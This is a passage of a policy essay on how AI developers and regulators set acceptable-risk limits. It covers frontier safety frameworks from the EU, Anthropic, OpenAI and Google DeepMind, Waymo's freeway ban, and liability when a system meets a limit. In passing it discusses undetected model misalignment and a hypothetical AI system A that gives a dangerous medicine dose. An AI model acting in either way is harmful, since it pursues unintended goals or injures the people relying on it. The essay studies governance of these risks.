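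Aviation faces a similar problem with its own software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing could show that a program meets the 1-in-a-billion standard. Certification guidance therefore requires more rigorous development and checking for software whose failure would be more serious, rather than assigning a probability to programming errors. So even the industry with the best-known numerical target relies on evidence about how software was developed and checked where it cannot measure the risk.

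### What the current frameworks require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Developers who sign the chapter must define tiers of risk, at least partly by what a model can do, and explain when they would consider a risk acceptable, with a margin for error. They may release a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The Code asks them to estimate the probability and severity of a harm, in numbers or in words, but sets no maximum for either.

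Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, went further in one respect. The company committed to keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and to pausing development if the required protections were not ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasoned that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world might end up less safe.

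Version 3.4, which Anthropic listed as current on 2 December 2026, says developers should make "a strong argument" for safety once a model crosses certain thresholds. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The developer should then argue that such people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

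The numbers in the policy measure capability, not the probability of harm. One threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and explain whether the benefits justify those risks.

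Anthropic announced in February that these reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are in words. The report calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". (Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.) If "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and its harm is not mitigated is 1 in 250. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000, the chance is 1 in 25,000, so two readers could accept the report's wording and still differ by a factor of 100 on the risk.

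Outside reviewers have had to assess claims in the same terms. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR had access to unpublished material for both reviews, but without a numerical limit, it could test only whether Anthropic's reasoning supported its description of the risk, not whether the risk was below an agreed maximum.

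OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also starts from capabilities. It covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models that reach its "High" capability level need safeguards before release, and models that reach "Critical" also need them during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

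On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded to that uncertainty without first measuring how often Astra would help anyone attack a computer system. This approach puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, which makes sense when a mistake could do great harm.

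Less than two weeks later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising the framework and that new monitoring had added about 20% to its computing costs. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to its *Path to Astra*, a model at this threshold can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release Astra, with stronger safeguards. Reaching a capability threshold therefore changes what the developer has to show, but does not by itself stop a release.

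Google DeepMind follows a similar approach in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company prepares and reviews a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases a goal to work towards, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

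None of these frameworks sets a probability of harm above which a developer must not release a model. That is defensible for catastrophes, since a precise limit would be little use if nobody could tell whether a model met it. But it leaves developers a lot of room to decide how much risk is acceptable. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outsider cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would have to stop a release.

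Companies can hold models back without setting a probability threshold. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release a more powerful internal model. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. But a company can also choose to end its own pause, and without a stated limit it is hard for anyone else to object.

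For common harms, developers have less excuse for leaving numbers out of their frameworks. OpenAI has forecast how often its models would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior and checked those forecasts after release. It could publish a maximum rate for each kind before it knew the results.

### Waymo's record and its freeway ban

Driverless cars show that a good average safety record may not prevent restrictions after a few alarming events. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, a November 2026 article in Fortune. On 11 November, California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back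 traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

The case against the ban is that passengers would still have to travel. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and Waymo's cars have 0.18 on the same roads. If a ban moves 10 million miles of travel from Waymo to human drivers, it causes about eight extra injury crashes. The victims won't know that the ban contributed to their injuries, so its harm is harder to see than a driverless car's mistake, such as driving into a work zone, that anyone can watch on video.

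Stopping after any single event would also punish safe operators for being large. A system that exactly meets a limit of one serious harm a year on average has a 63% chance of causing at least one in a given year, so this rule would halt it in most years. Even a system ten times safer would have about a 10% chance of a halt each year. If one reported incident can close a business, its managers have a strong reason not to report incidents.

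The case for the ban is that the 82% covers all of Waymo's driving and may be a poor guide to how its cars behave when police close a freeway. Those situations make up a tiny share of the miles, so the cars could handle them badly and still have an excellent average. Several cars made a similar mistake, which suggests a fault in their shared software rather than bad luck. A ban that waited for injury statistics would come only after the same fault had injured road workers.

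Waymo's mileage is also better evidence about injuries than about deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than American drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. Even this least demanding version of the test would take roughly all the driving in Waymo's analysis. The company can therefore have strong evidence about ordinary crashes but know little about the rare accidents that freeway speeds make more likely.

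On these facts the ban seems reasonable, mainly because it was narrow. California stopped the cars where they had gone wrong and let them keep driving where the statistics were good. If it had also banned them from city streets, the argument about extra crashes would have been much harder to answer.

A regulator could treat A in the same way after the dangerous dose. If rerunning the prompt reveals a stable fault, the regulator could block questions about the medicine until A corrects the fault, and should apply the same order to B. If the reply was just a very unlikely output, the accident gives little reason to stop a system that was within its limit. The EU's Code allows this kind of judgment. It requires developers to report serious incidents, normally within ten days of learning of their part in a death, but doesn't make withdrawal automatic.

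### Should meeting the limit protect a developer from claims?

Suppose A proves that its system met the regulator's limit when it gave the dangerous dose. A could argue that the regulator has already weighed the system's risks and benefits, with more time and expertise than a jury. If a court made A pay anyway, it would be applying a second standard that A could not have known in advance. A fixed limit would also protect developers from jurors' hindsight bias.

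American law gives this argument some weight but does not usually treat it as decisive. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a court may consider compliance with a safety regulation when it decides whether a design was defective, but a product can comply and still be defective. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's claims that its design was unsafe under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a claim over a drug's warning label that the same agency had approved. The Court relied partly on a provision that Congress wrote for medical devices but not for drugs, so whether AI developers get such protection would depend heavily on how legislators word the rules.

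One reason not to treat meeting the limit as a complete defence is that a developer may also have a duty to reduce the risk below it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, so a company can't simply stop once it gets below 1 in 10,000. Likewise, A could have met its limit and still been negligent if it left out a cheap filter that would have caught the dose.

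The estimate may also be wrong, because a regulator relies largely on the developer's own tests, which can be off by a factor of ten or more for rare harms. A complete defence would reward a developer for finding the lowest estimate of risk and give it no reason to look for failures after release. If the standard requires only that a risk be "low" or "sufficiently minimized", a court could not confidently decide whether the developer had met it.

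Most importantly, a regulator who allows *k* harms a year expects about *k* victims. The regulator accepts their injuries because the system benefits everybody else, but that is no reason for the victims to bear the cost. A service that meets a strict limit could afford to compensate them. If it gives 365 billion replies a year and causes one loss of $1 million, compensation costs less than a thousandth of a cent per reply. Airlines already work under both kinds of rule. They fly aircraft that regulators have certified as safe, and under the Montreal Convention of 1999 they must still compensate passengers injured in accidents on international flights, up to a set amount, even if nobody was at fault.

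The defence is more convincing against punishment. A fine or punitive damages would punish A for taking a risk that the regulator expressly permitted, which A does not deserve if it tested honestly and reported what it found. A should lose the defence if it concealed test results, or if it kept the system running after learning that the true risk was above the limit.
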